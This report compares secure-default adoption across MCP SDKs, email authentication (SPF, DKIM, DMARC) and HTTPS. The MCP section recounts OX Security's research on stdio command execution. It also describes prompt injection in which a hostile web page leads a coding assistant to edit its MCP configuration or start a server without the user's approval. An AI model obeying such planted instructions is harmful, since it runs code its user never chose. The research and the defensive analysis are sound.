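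The default also covers only half of the original problem, because MongoDB still doesn't require a password unless someone turns that check on. MongoDB's *Network and Configuration Hardening for Self-Managed Deployments* tells administrators to secure the database before they open it to the internet, but there is no second safeguard if they forget.

Other people can also undo the default before an administrator sees it. Morag found 763 container images (ready-made packages of software and settings) that made MongoDB listen to every network. Most had few users, but two had been downloaded more than 15,000 times each. Running such an image removes the protection that MongoDB's makers had added, although this doesn't expose the database by itself. The administrator may only discover the change after connecting the database to the internet. Of the 3,100 open databases that Morag counted, attackers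 had wiped 1,416 and left a ransom note.

A stricter default might spread faster among MCP servers than it did among databases, because developers replace the servers so often. Each new server built with an up-to-date SDK will get that SDK's current default. Servers that stay online for months would be the last to change, and in Padilla's scans the critical servers were more likely than others to stay online.

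## Who answers for an unsafe default in shared code?

MongoDB's makers eventually changed its default. In OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* (April 2026), four researchers called for a comparable change to MCP's official SDKs. Anthropic had already declined to make it. The dispute was over stdio, the connection a host uses when it starts a server on the same machine.

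To start a local server, a host needs a command, which is a program's name and any options. The command usually comes from a configuration file. The SDK passes it to the operating system, and the client finds out whether the program is an MCP server only after it starts. If it isn't, the client reports an error, but the program has already run.

This matters little when the employee sets up a file server on her own laptop, where she could already run any program. But suppose her company has a web application for building assistants, with a form for adding MCP servers. If the application passes the form's contents to the SDK, anyone who can reach the form can run programs on the company's machine.

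### From first contact to publication

OX Security, which sells software security products, began its research in November 2025. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the team first noticed the behaviour in GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant that let users enter the command that starts a server. The researchers suspected a library from LangChain, whose tools many developers use to build agents, but traced the behaviour to MCP's own code.

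OX Security contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the developer of a rival safeguard. Anthropic had handed MCP to a foundation a month earlier, but the two lead maintainers, who can veto any decision, both came to that role from Anthropic. OX also made more than 30 disclosures across the wider ecosystem. It told Anthropic that it planned to publish, and says Anthropic did not object. OX published its report on 15 April.

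### How many systems were at risk?

The figures that made headlines are all OX's own, and some rest on much firmer evidence than others.

| OX's figure | What lies behind it |
|---|---|
| More than 150 million downloads | Download counts for the SDK and software built on it |
| More than 7,000 public servers | A scan of internet addresses |
| Up to 200,000 vulnerable instances | An extrapolation from the scan |
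| Six live production platforms | OX ran commands on each of them |
| More than ten CVEs rated high or critical | Flaws in individual products |

The download total probably counts some installations twice. Flyingpenguin gives 73 million downloads for MCP's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, which add up to 152 million. But LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the SDK, so installing either one usually downloads the SDK too.

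People stated the estimate of 200,000 with more certainty as they repeated it. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* explains that OX extrapolated the figure from the servers it had found, but the same article ends by saying OX "documented" 200,000 servers. Even the 7,000 are not all proven cases. A scan can find a machine that runs the relevant software, but the machine is open to this attack only if an outsider can influence the command.

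The best evidence is the six platforms and the CVEs, which show that the problem existed in products people used. The table in OX Security's report covers ten products and lists three as patched, six as reported to their makers, and one as having added a warning.

### What OX wanted changed

OX asked for four changes, according to flyingpenguin:

- SDKs would start only programs listed in a fixed file, called a manifest, instead of accepting any command.
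- They would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before an application could build commands from changeable input.
- Marketplaces would require each server to come with a security manifest signed by a verified developer.

SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* adds a request for sandboxing, which limits what a running program can reach.

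Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who led the research, argued that a safer default need not make MCP less useful. He told bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, that the SDKs could block arbitrary commands by default instead of allowing them, and let developers who need them use a flag. The flag's name would make clear that the function runs any command and that nobody should expose it to user input.

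### What Anthropic actually said

Anthropic issued no public statement of its own. The only on-the-record comment VentureBeat found from the company was the word "expected", but OX made public two longer statements from Anthropic.

In the first response, which flyingpenguin reproduces, Anthropic called the behaviour an explicit part of how stdio servers work and added, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". In the second, which ITPro reproduces, Anthropic did not consider the finding a valid vulnerability because the user had to approve "the file change". But a stranger who fills in a web form never triggers a request to approve a file change, so the second response seems to address a different finding, in which text from a website leads a coding assistant to edit its own MCP configuration.

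In OX's summary, Anthropic's position is that developers must check their inputs. LangChain gave the clearest direct statement of this view, telling OX that application authors were responsible for checking untrusted input.

Nine days after OX first contacted it, Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters, the components that connect an application to local servers. The researchers told VentureBeat that the change "didn't fix anything". Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, called it a meaningful step but said that "guidance is not an architectural control".

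The MCP project's policy, as Model Context Protocol summarised it by July 2026, is the closest thing to a first-hand account of the maintainers' reasoning. Under it, the SDK does not try to protect the client from a malicious local server, because that server can already run code once someone has chosen to run it. Stdio is "not a sandbox", and whoever runs a server with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation. The rule is sensible when the right person has chosen the server, but OX's complaint was about applications that let someone else choose it.

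OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 13 other projects and products whose makers also rejected OX's reports, including some from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and GitHub. Some makers replied that their products were meant to run code, and others that they supplied only the connecting layer. Others ran the commands in a sandbox. OX accepted that a sandbox protected other customers' data, but pointed out that an attacker could still use the computing power for free. These companies' agreement with Anthropic is weak evidence that it was right, since most of them would have had to do extra work if it was wrong.

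### The same feature in older tools

Hirschberg (2026) gave the fullest defence of the design in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*. He is chief technology officer of ARMO, another security company. He accepted that OX's research was sound and that the affected products had real bugs, but argued that many developer tools also read a command from a file and run it. Jupyter, a popular data analysis tool, has done so since about 2015, and nobody calls that a critical flaw.

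His best example is Git, which tracks changes to source code and, by design, automatically runs scripts from a particular folder. In 2024 researchers found a vulnerability that let a malicious project place its own script in that folder while a user was copying the project. By the same reasoning, an SDK that starts local programs is working as intended, and an application that lets a stranger choose the program is at fault.

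Hirschberg thought a more useful question was what stands between a change to the file and the moment the command runs.

| Tool | Protection before the command runs | Hirschberg's rating |
|---|---|---|
| direnv, which loads settings for a folder | The user approves the file, and again after any edit | Strong |
| MCP in Claude Desktop and Cursor | The user approves each server and restarts the client | Medium |
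| Automatic tasks in Visual Studio Code | The user trusts the folder once | Medium |
| Installation scripts in npm, a package installer | The user can turn them off | Weak |
| Set-up commands in Dev Containers | None | None |

The comparison shows that MCP's design is not unusually risky, but it could still be unsafe. Hirschberg notes that a worm used npm's installation scripts to spread through more than 795 packages in late 2025. He also concedes that all these tools rely on a person reading the file before the command runs. An AI agent can now edit that file while following instructions hidden in a web page.

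### Which mistakes could an SDK prevent?

The defence is strongest when an application doesn't control who can use it. LangFlow, IBM's tool for building AI workflows, let anyone who reached its web page add a server without logging in, and researchers found 915 copies on the public internet. The SDK receives only a command and can't tell who supplied it, so only LangFlow's developers could have kept strangers from adding servers.

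OX replies that too many developers made the same mistake for the SDK to be blameless. Its advisory lists five more products in which other researchers had reported similar flaws. One was MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own tool for testing servers, so even people close to the protocol got this wrong. However, OX doesn't report how many of the applications it examined handled commands safely. Without that number, it is hard to know whether the SDKs lead most developers into this mistake or only a careless minority.

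The two products that restricted commands, Flowise and Upsonic, accepted only certain programs, but OX got round the restriction because some permitted programs can run other code. This undermines the advice that developers should simply check their inputs, since these developers had. It also undermines OX's request for the SDKs to block risky programs by default. Many MCP servers start through the same general-purpose programs, so a list strict enough to be safe would block many legitimate servers.

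Two other products, DocsGPT and Letta, make an explicit opt-in look more promising. Their web pages offered only remote servers, but the code behind the pages still accepted local ones, which the developers apparently hadn't meant to offer to the public. If the SDK had kept local commands off until someone enabled them, that might have stopped the attack even if nobody had noticed the danger.

The same opt-in would do less for desktop applications. A program such as Claude Desktop exists partly to start whatever local servers its user chooses, so its developers would turn the flag on permanently. If every beginner tutorial also included that step, the flag would soon mean little. Still, a reviewer could search a company's code for the flag, which is easier than tracing every path from a web form to a command.

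Application developers and SDK authors therefore share responsibility. Developers have to decide who may supply a command, because only they know who uses their product. SDK authors can make sure developers realise they are making that decision, though this adds one setting for those who need local servers. Anthropic's reported argument supports keeping the feature, but doesn't justify having it on in applications that don't need it.

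### Consent before a local server starts

In July 2025, before OX began its research, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed a safeguard against a related danger. At the time, a link on a web page could make some clients install a local server and run its command at once. The proposal, SEP-1024, introduced MCP's rule on one-click installation.

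A client MUST show the exact command, warn that it may be dangerous, and let the user cancel. The user has to approve the command with a deliberate action, such as clicking a button. The proposal is Final, so these rules are settled, but they apply only to clients that offer one-click set-up. They also don't change the messages between client and server, so a server can't detect a client that skips the dialog.

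Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, already had such a dialog when Delimarsky wrote the proposal. In *Visual Studio Code And The MCP Installation Prompt*, on den.dev, he explained that earlier versions ran a local server's command as soon as the user clicked "Install Server". He welcomed the dialog but expected it to have limits, because Windows users had been clicking through similar warnings for decades. He thought sandboxing would be the biggest improvement.

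The dialog also had a gap that even a careful user couldn't have noticed. *Envade* (Luz, 2026) reported that the dialog displayed five fields of a server's configuration and silently installed five more. The hidden fields included environment variables (settings that a program reads as it starts), which an attacker could use to make a familiar-looking server run hostile code. Microsoft fixed the flaw in version 1.119.1 by adding environment variables and two other fields to the dialog. SEP-1024 mentions the command, its arguments and its parameters but not environment variables, so a developer could have followed its wording and still left them out.

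A consent dialog would not have helped with most of the products in OX's report, because when a stranger adds a server through a company's web page, the attacker is the one who sees the dialog. Consent is more relevant to coding assistants. In Windsurf, an AI code editor, OX found that a malicious web page could lead the assistant to add a server and start it without approval. The other assistants OX tested requested the user's approval at least once, but VentureBeat argued that this is not informed consent if the request shows a change to a file without explaining that the change will run a program.

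### The SDKs after the report

At the start of May 2026, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had made none of the SDK changes that OX had requested. In an undated article, the security company Cantina also describes SDKs that take a command and launch it, and quotes the Python code that does so. Neither account shows whether releases later in the year changed this.

Makers of host applications can fix part of the problem without waiting for the SDKs to change. Hirschberg suggested that MCP adopt the method used by direnv, which stores a fingerprint of the file the user approved and asks for approval again if the file changes. If a web page tricked the employee's assistant into altering the command for her file server, the host would stop and show her the new command before running it.

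## How did email come to require sender authentication?

Email servers originally accepted messages from anyone, as an MCP server without a login does, and a sender could put any address in the "From" line. Engineers wrote three standards to fix this, all of which are still voluntary. Large senders now follow them mainly because Google, Yahoo and Microsoft may refuse their mail if they don't.

### Two sender addresses, and no check on either

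SMTP (Simple Mail Transfer Protocol), which dates from the early 1980s, carries email between servers. The sending server first gives the envelope sender, which is the address to which failure notices should go. It then transmits the message, whose From line contains the address that most mail programs show the reader. SMTP doesn't require the two addresses to match or either to be genuine.

Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026) note in *From Matrix to Metrics* that email's designers built in little security, but also that a message can legitimately come from a server that doesn't belong to the domain in its From line. For example, a university may forward mail to its former students, and a shop may pay another company to send its newsletter. A fraudster can use the same freedom to send an invoice that seems to come from accounts@company.example. Encryption between mail servers, a separate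 extension, doesn't prevent this, because it hides the message from eavesdroppers without checking who wrote it.

### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC each check

All three standards rely on DNS, the internet's public directory, where a domain's owner can publish short text records that any mail server can look up.

| Standard | What the domain owner publishes | What the receiving server checks |
|---|---|---|
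| SPF (Sender Policy Framework) | A list of the servers that may send its mail | Is the server that is connecting on the list of the envelope sender's domain? |
| DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) | A public key | Does the signature on the message match the key of the domain that signed it? |
| DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) | A policy for mail that fails, and an address for reports | Does a domain that passed SPF or DKIM match the one in the From line? |

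SPF and DKIM both leave gaps. SPF checks only the envelope sender, which the reader rarely sees. A DKIM signature shows that nobody has altered the body or the signed headers since the signing domain sent them, but a criminal can sign messages with their own domain. If a message has no signature, the receiver can't tell whether it is a forgery or the sender doesn't use DKIM.

DMARC closes these gaps by linking the SPF or DKIM result to the domain in the From line. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, call this link alignment. The default, "relaxed" alignment, only requires the authenticated domain and the From domain to belong to the same organisation, so a signature by mail.company.example counts for company.example, while "strict" alignment requires an exact match. A message passes DMARC if either SPF or DKIM gives an aligned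 pass.

### A forged invoice under three policies

Suppose a fraudster who owns attacker.example wants one of the company's customers to pay a false invoice.

1. He publishes an SPF record and a DKIM key for attacker.example, as anyone can for a domain of their own.
2. His server gives an address at attacker.example as the envelope sender and signs the message for attacker.example. The From line reads accounts@company.example.
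3. The customer's mail server checks SPF and DKIM. Both pass, because the fraudster's own records are in order.
4. The server looks up the DMARC record of company.example. Neither of the domains that passed matches it, so the message fails DMARC.

What happens next depends on the policy in the company's record.

| Policy | What the company asks for | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| none | Nothing | The invoice, unless a spam filter happens to catch it |
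| quarantine | Treat the message as suspicious | The invoice, but in the spam folder |
| reject | Treat the use of its name as invalid | Nothing, if the customer's server honours the request |

Under "none", the customer is no safer than if the company had published no record. The standard forbids receivers to change how they handle mail because of that policy. The company may learn of the fraud afterwards, but only if its DMARC record includes an address to request regular reports from receivers on mail that uses its name.

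A stricter policy can also leave gaps. Länge and colleagues point out that an owner can set "reject" for the main domain and "none" for its subdomains. The fraudster can then invent a subdomain and write from accounts@support.company.example. DMARC also doesn't block lookalike names, so if he registers company-invoices.example, his invoice will pass every check.

### The reject policies of 2014

In 2009 the IETF standardised a similar scheme, which let domain owners declare that they signed their mail, but retired it in 2013 because hardly anyone had used it. DMARC did better because some of the largest mail companies wanted it. Zwicky, who co-wrote the first DMARC RFC, worked at Yahoo. That RFC, *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Kucherawy and Zwicky, 2015), was an independent submission published for information, not as a standard.

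Yahoo and AOL had already set the DMARC policy for their consumer addresses to "reject" in 2014. This made these addresses harder to forge, but it also broke mailing lists, including for people who used neither service.

Suppose a woman with a Yahoo address posts to a gardening mailing list. The list's server sends her message to every subscriber, leaves her address in the From line and adds a footer. SPF can pass only for the list's own domain, which doesn't match Yahoo's, and the footer invalidates Yahoo's signature. Yahoo asks receiving servers to reject mail that fails both checks, so the subscribers' servers refuse the message. The list's software then treats the subscribers' addresses as dead and may unsubscribe their owners, including people who have never used Yahoo.

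List operators responded by changing the From line. Some replace the author's address with the list's, and others disguise it, so that bob@example.com becomes something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. According to Herr and Levine, all mailing list software has adopted some workaround of this kind. Developers have spent a decade looking for a way to leave the From line alone, but none of their methods is widely used.

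Other large providers were slower to do the same. Spam Resource's *Finding DMARC when it isn't there?* (2017) reported that Google and Microsoft still had no comparable policy on their consumer addresses.

### What the 2026 standard says about "reject"

DMARC became an IETF standards-track document only in May 2026, when Herr and Levine's revision replaced the 2015 text. The revision is a Proposed Standard, the first level of that track, and has the IETF's usual rough consensus. It says that domains whose users might post to mailing lists SHOULD NOT publish "reject", the policy that Yahoo and AOL chose. Domains that still want to publish it should first spend at least a month at "none", then just as long at "quarantine", and compare the results.

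The working group had considered stronger wording. In a February 2024 thread on the IETF DMARC mailing list, *DMARCbis WGLC Significant(ish) Issue*, Herr noticed that the draft contradicted itself. One passage said domains for general-purpose email MUST NOT use "reject", and another said SHOULD NOT. The final text keeps the weaker SHOULD NOT for domain owners.

It is stricter with receivers, who MUST NOT refuse a message solely because the sender's policy is "reject". If they have no other evidence, they must treat the message as if the policy were "quarantine". An earlier passage in the same document makes the ban on refusal only a SHOULD NOT, so a similar inconsistency survived into the published standard. The inconsistency may matter little in practice. Herr and Levine admit that few receivers take such precautions and that their advice is unlikely to change this.

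Participation is still voluntary on both sides. A domain owner can opt out by publishing no record, and the receiver always makes the final decision about a message. The new standard's default is also permissive, because receivers treat an otherwise valid record that omits the policy as if its policy were "none".

### Google, Yahoo and Microsoft set conditions

In 2022 Google began to require some form of authentication for all mail sent to Gmail addresses. Kumaran (2023), who managed Gmail's security products, wrote in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%. The figure is Google's own. In the same post, on 3 October 2023, he announced stricter rules for bulk senders, with Yahoo's support. Microsoft followed in 2025.

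| | Google and Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2024 | May 2025 |
| Threshold | 5,000 messages a day | 5,000 messages a day to its consumer addresses |
| Authentication | SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record | SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record |
| Weakest DMARC policy accepted | none | none, though Microsoft recommends reject |
| Unsubscribing | One click | A working link |

Google also required senders to keep the rate at which recipients report their messages as spam below a limit. Texas A&M University told staff in *Google Sender Guidelines* that the one-click rule would start in June 2024, later than the other rules. The figure for Microsoft's threshold comes from *DMARC Enforcement*, a guide by DMARC Creator, which makes a tool for writing DMARC records.

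The companies enforced the rules gradually. Proofpoint, an email security company, describes a period of "soft enforcement" meant to avoid accidentally blocking legitimate mail. That period ended at Gmail in November 2025. *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026* (Satish M, 2026) reports that Gmail has since increasingly rejected mail that breaks the rules, sometimes temporarily and sometimes permanently. The rules have not changed since 2024.

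Google says Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65% drop, according to AutoSPF's *Google & Yahoo's Bulk Sender Mandate*. Outsiders can't check this number, and it doesn't measure fraud, because unauthenticated mail falls both when forgers give up and when legitimate newsletters start signing their mail. Yahoo had released no figures when dmarcian, a company that sells DMARC services, reviewed the effects of the rules.

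DMARC records are public, however, so anyone can count them. Red Sift's *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance* tracked almost 73 million domains and found that 2.32 million more of them had a record on 18 December 2024 than on 1 February. Red Sift, which sells DMARC services, reports that adoption was more than twice as fast as in the same period of 2023. At the 2023 rate, fewer than half as many domains would have added a record.

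The bulk-sender rules worked quickly because a shop that ignored them risked its own offers not arriving. When DMARC was voluntary, ignoring it mainly exposed other people to forged mail. The rules closely resemble the mandate with a penalty in the adoption model, except that companies that receive mail imposed the penalty, rather than a government or a standards body.

Few receivers could have done this. A small provider that refused unauthenticated newsletters in 2010 would probably only have annoyed its customers. Berezin examined the million most popular domains in July 2026 in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*. Of those that receive mail, 21.8% used Google's business service and 16.8% used Microsoft's, while the next provider he could name had 1.9%. These figures cover organisations' domains, not the personal addresses at which the bulk-sender rules are mainly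 aimed, but they give an idea of how concentrated email has become.

### Publishing a record and enforcing it

SPF spread first and most widely. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found it on 60.2% of popular domains. Länge and colleagues cite several measurements from before 2019 that put DMARC adoption below 5%. In their own daily scans of the 100,000 most popular domains, adoption rose from 55.6% in April 2025 to 58.4% in December.

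Far fewer domains have a policy requesting that receivers act. The next table adds two surveys to those of Länge and Berezin. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* used a similar list of top domains, and DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* covered 5.5 million domains. Both come from companies in the DMARC business. The last column is calculated from the other two or from the surveys' own counts.

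| Survey | Domains | Publish a record | Of those, enforce | Enforcing share of all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Länge and colleagues, April 2025 | Top 100,000 | 55.6% | 48.8% | 27% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | Top million | 46% | 46.9% | 22% |
| Chenard, August 2026 | 99,300 of the top 100,000 | 58.1% | 64.0% | 37% |
| DMARCguard, 2026 | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 42.0% | 13% |

Less popular domains adopt DMARC less often, which explains the low figures in the last row. The gap between the first and third rows is harder to explain, since the two surveys looked at similar domains and found similar numbers of records. Länge and colleagues used a stricter test, which counted a record as offering no protection if it left subdomains at "none", and they excluded invalid records from their percentage. Some owners must also have tightened their policies in the sixteen months between the two scans, but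 Berezin's data don't suggest a rapid shift. The enforcing share fell by 0.44 percentage points in the thirty days before his snapshot.

Only the strictest setting keeps a forged invoice out of both the inbox and the spam folder. In April 2025, 14.7% of the domains that Länge and colleagues scanned applied that setting to all their mail, including mail from subdomains.

### Why so many owners stop at "none"

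The standard tells owners to begin with "none". A company may have forgotten that an old server sends its receipts, or may not know that the marketing department has hired an outside sender. If it published "reject" immediately, those messages could go undelivered. The reports it receives under "none" show which of its own mail fails authentication, so it can fix the causes before it tightens the policy. Herr and Levine warn that this may take many months.

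Most owners follow the first half of this advice. Of the 4,069 domains that added a valid record during the scans by Länge and colleagues, 63% started with one that gave recipients no protection. Far fewer move on to enforcement. Of the domains that began the eight months with an unprotective policy and an address for reports, about 11% had a consistently enforced policy by the end.

Owners who skip the first stage seem to have problems. Among domains that went straight from no record to the strictest configuration, 290 kept it and 159 dropped the record. Some of the 159 may only have had technical faults, because the researchers counted any domain they couldn't reach as having no record.

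Companies also have an incentive to leave their policy at "none". A company that tightens its policy too early loses its own invoices and gets complaints from angry customers. If it stays at "none", much of the harm falls on people who receive forged mail in its name. Anderson found the same mismatch in bank fraud.

The large receivers' 2024 rules accepted a DMARC policy of "none". Berezin found that adoption jumped when the rules arrived, but enforcement didn't rise to match. The most common record in his data contains only the DMARC version and the policy "none". Exactly this text appeared on 58,064 domains, and another 32,682 had it without the final semicolon. Together they make up a fifth of all the records he found. None of these records gives an address for reports, so the domains' owners aren't gathering the information they would need to move to a stricter policy. He concludes that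 people copied a starter record to satisfy a checklist and never returned to it.

Google's rules still require these bulk senders to set up both SPF and DKIM, and at least one has to pass for the domain in the From line. This lets a receiver build up a reputation for that domain and filter accordingly, even if the sender doesn't publish "reject". But the sender's customers need it to publish "reject" if they are to be protected against forgeries at every provider that honours the policy. The rules therefore secured the part of DMARC that helps Google and left the decision to publish "reject" to the domain owner. By contrast, a 2017 directive that required US federal agencies to publish "reject" raised their use of DMARC from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026).

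Google and Yahoo could defend the lower bar. If they had demanded "reject" in February 2024, many senders would have published it before finding all their own servers, and a lot of legitimate mail would have gone missing. According to Länge and colleagues, both companies describe "none" as sufficient at first. But almost three years later, neither has set a date for requiring a stricter policy.

### Who paid for it

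Mailing list operators did the most work and benefited the least. They had to rewrite their software because of a decision by Yahoo and AOL, and their subscribers could no longer easily see who had written a message or reply to that person.

Forwarding can also cause SPF to fail. When a university forwards a message to a former student, the university's server isn't on the original sender's SPF list. A DKIM signature usually remains valid because the university doesn't alter the text. The new standard therefore requires domains with a "reject" policy to sign their mail with DKIM and not rely on SPF alone. If a bank doesn't sign its mail, a customer with an alumni address may not receive it, and neither the customer nor the university can fix the bank's settings.

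The DMARC requirement doesn't apply to small senders below the 5,000-message threshold, but Google's 2022 rule does. Businesses that use a large provider get help with authentication. Chenard found DMARC records on 89.4% of domains whose mail Microsoft handles and 80.6% of those with Google, after adjusting for popularity, compared with 58.1% overall. He cautions that this doesn't show the providers caused the difference, since careful organisations may be more likely to choose them.

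Someone who runs a mail server alone has to set up and maintain all of it, and the big providers may still distrust a new server. Berezin reports that the share of popular domains with their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. Much of that decline must have other causes, such as the convenience of hosted services, and it was under way years before the bulk-sender rules. But each domain that moves to Google or Microsoft gives them more power over what independent servers must do to get their mail accepted.

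## How did encryption become the default on the web?

Web pages, like email, were originally sent unencrypted. Engineers added encryption in the 1990s, but it was optional. Today nearly every page that people open is encrypted, and since autumn 2026 Google's Chrome browser has asked users for permission before opening a public site that isn't. Some governments ordered that their own sites be encrypted, but no standard ever required it for all other sites.

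### What TLS does, and why sites went without it

When a browser loads a page over plain HTTP, anyone who controls a network along the way, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can read the page, change it or send the visitor to another site. HTTPS runs HTTP over TLS, a protocol that encrypts the connection, reveals tampering and confirms that the server belongs to the domain in the address bar. To offer HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to its domain. Certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser's maker decides which authorities to trust.

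*Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a single-domain certificate. The site's owner had to generate a key with obscure commands, prove control of the domain and sometimes wait days for an answer. Installing the certificate then often took over an hour. Owners had to repeat all this every year or so, and about 20% of certificates expired before anyone renewed them.

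Owners also saw little reason to encrypt their sites. A bakery that lists its opening hours online gains almost nothing by encrypting them, although an attacker could use its unprotected page to send malware to its customers. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) attributes the low adoption to HTTPS being "an option, not a default", so each owner first had to learn of it and decide that visitors needed it. In the adoption model's terms, the cost *c* was high and the private benefit *b* was low.

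### How much of the web is encrypted?

Google and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, both publish the share of page loads that use HTTPS. The long-run Firefox figures below come from *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues), and most of the Chrome figures come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). The late-2015 figure, also based on Firefox data, comes from Let's Encrypt's *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025). The 2016 and 2017 figures come from Threatpost's *Half of Chrome Pageloads Are HTTPS*, Google (2016) and Neowin's *More Chrome traffic is encrypted than ever before*.

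| Date | Browser | Page loads over HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Firefox | Under 30% |
| 2015 | Chrome | About 30–45%, depending on the platform |
| Late 2015 | Firefox | 39% |
| Autumn 2016 | Firefox | 50% for the first time |
| November 2016 | Chrome on desktop | More than half |
| October 2017 | Chrome | 64% on Android, over 75% on Mac |
| About 2020 | Chrome | About 95–99% on most platforms |
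| End of 2024 | Firefox, old count | Over 80% |
| January 2025 | Firefox, new count | 92% |
| October 2025 | Chrome, public sites only | From nearly 97% on Linux to over 99% on Android and Mac |

The two Firefox counts differ because Mozilla's older one handled errors, redirects and cached pages in ways that understated HTTPS. Many of the pages still unencrypted in the newer count are local, such as a home router's settings page. Excluding local pages, about 97% of Firefox's page loads used HTTPS. The latest figures measure requests instead of page loads. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 98.6% of human requests and 87.8% of bot requests on Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic for many websites, were encrypted in July 2026.

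Browsing habits also affect these numbers. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of two people who open the same nine unencrypted Google search results. One opens each result in a new tab, so 10% of her page loads are encrypted. The other returns to Google's encrypted results page before opening the next, so 50% of his are. Small differences between surveys therefore mean little, but the rise from under a third to well over nine-tenths is too large to be explained by how page loads are counted.

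Some countries are well below the global averages. In January 2025, the share in Firefox was 96.8% in North America but only 51.2% in Sudan and 55.2% in Myanmar.

### Surveillance and the IETF's response

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, that described how the agency and its partners collected internet traffic in bulk. The IETF's main response was RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig, May 2014). It classes mass collection, whatever the collector's motives, as a technical attack that protocol designers should mitigate where possible. It doesn't make encryption mandatory, but designers must be able to explain how they considered the threat and justify their decisions.

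Felt and colleagues report that many large websites moved to HTTPS after surveillance and tampering became public. The timing is consistent with this, since the encrypted share rose by roughly ten percentage points between 2014 and the end of 2015, before free automated certificates were widely available. But Google also began to favour secure sites slightly in its search results in August 2014, and some internet providers in the same period were inserting advertisements into unencrypted pages, which gave publishers a commercial reason to encrypt.

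RFC 7258 probably did little to persuade site owners, because it addresses people who write protocols. Its influence is easier to see in the arguments over HTTP/2, QUIC and TLS 1.3.

### Free certificates

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. A program on the bakery's server asks it for a certificate and receives a random value, which the program publishes at an agreed address on the bakery's site. Let's Encrypt fetches the value to confirm that the requester controls the site, then issues the certificate. The program installs the certificate, which lasts 90 days, and repeats the process before it expires. Let's Encrypt's founders chose this short lifetime partly to encourage site owners to automate renewal, since few would want to do it by hand every quarter.

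A low price alone had not been enough to make encryption the default. Another authority, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged site owners to revoke them and didn't automate the whole process.

There is strong evidence that Let's Encrypt brought encryption to small sites. Aas and colleagues found that most sites using it were new to HTTPS. By January 2019 it supplied certificates to about 35% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular, and by January 2026, 60.7% of all websites used it, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let’s Encrypt for websites* (2026).

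Let's Encrypt explains much less of the rise in encrypted page loads. In early 2019 its certificates protected only 3.6% of new encrypted connections made by users of Firefox's test version. People spend most of their time on a few very popular sites, and most of those already had certificates from other providers. However, Let's Encrypt may have had a larger indirect effect, because browser makers could hardly have penalised every unencrypted site while a certificate still cost $178.

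Hosting companies did the remaining setup for many site owners. Mirian and colleagues scanned the million most popular sites in August 2017 and compared HTTPS use across hosts for sites outside the top 10,000. Cloudflare turned HTTPS on automatically for free, and 80.6% of the sites it hosted had it. The share was 23.8% at GoDaddy, whose cheapest plan didn't include HTTPS, and 25.4% among sites whose owners ran their own servers.

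These differences don't prove that the automatic setting caused the adoption, because owners who care about security may be more likely to choose Cloudflare. The French host OVH also turned HTTPS on automatically and reached only 49.2%, perhaps because it did so only for new sites. But server software made almost no difference to adoption, even where Let's Encrypt supplied a tool that handled certificates. The pattern fits the adoption model, in which a restrictive default works when someone else does most of the set-up.

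### Warnings, reserved features and search ranking

In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people not to type passwords or card numbers into unencrypted pages. In July 2018, Chrome started marking every HTTP page "Not secure". By then most page loads were already encrypted, so the warnings can't have started the rise in encryption.

The warnings may have helped encryption keep spreading. Between October 2016 and October 2017, the encrypted share of Chrome traffic on Android rose from 42% to 64%, and the number of top 100 sites that used HTTPS by default rose from 37 to 71. But Let's Encrypt was also growing fast that year, and there was no comparable group of sites without the warnings to measure against.

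Google's engineers have come to doubt the label's effect on users. In *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) write that people can overlook the label and that it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. Visitors never see it if an unencrypted page immediately redirects them to a secure one. The label may have influenced site owners more, since shops don't want "Not secure" next to their names, but none of these studies measured that.

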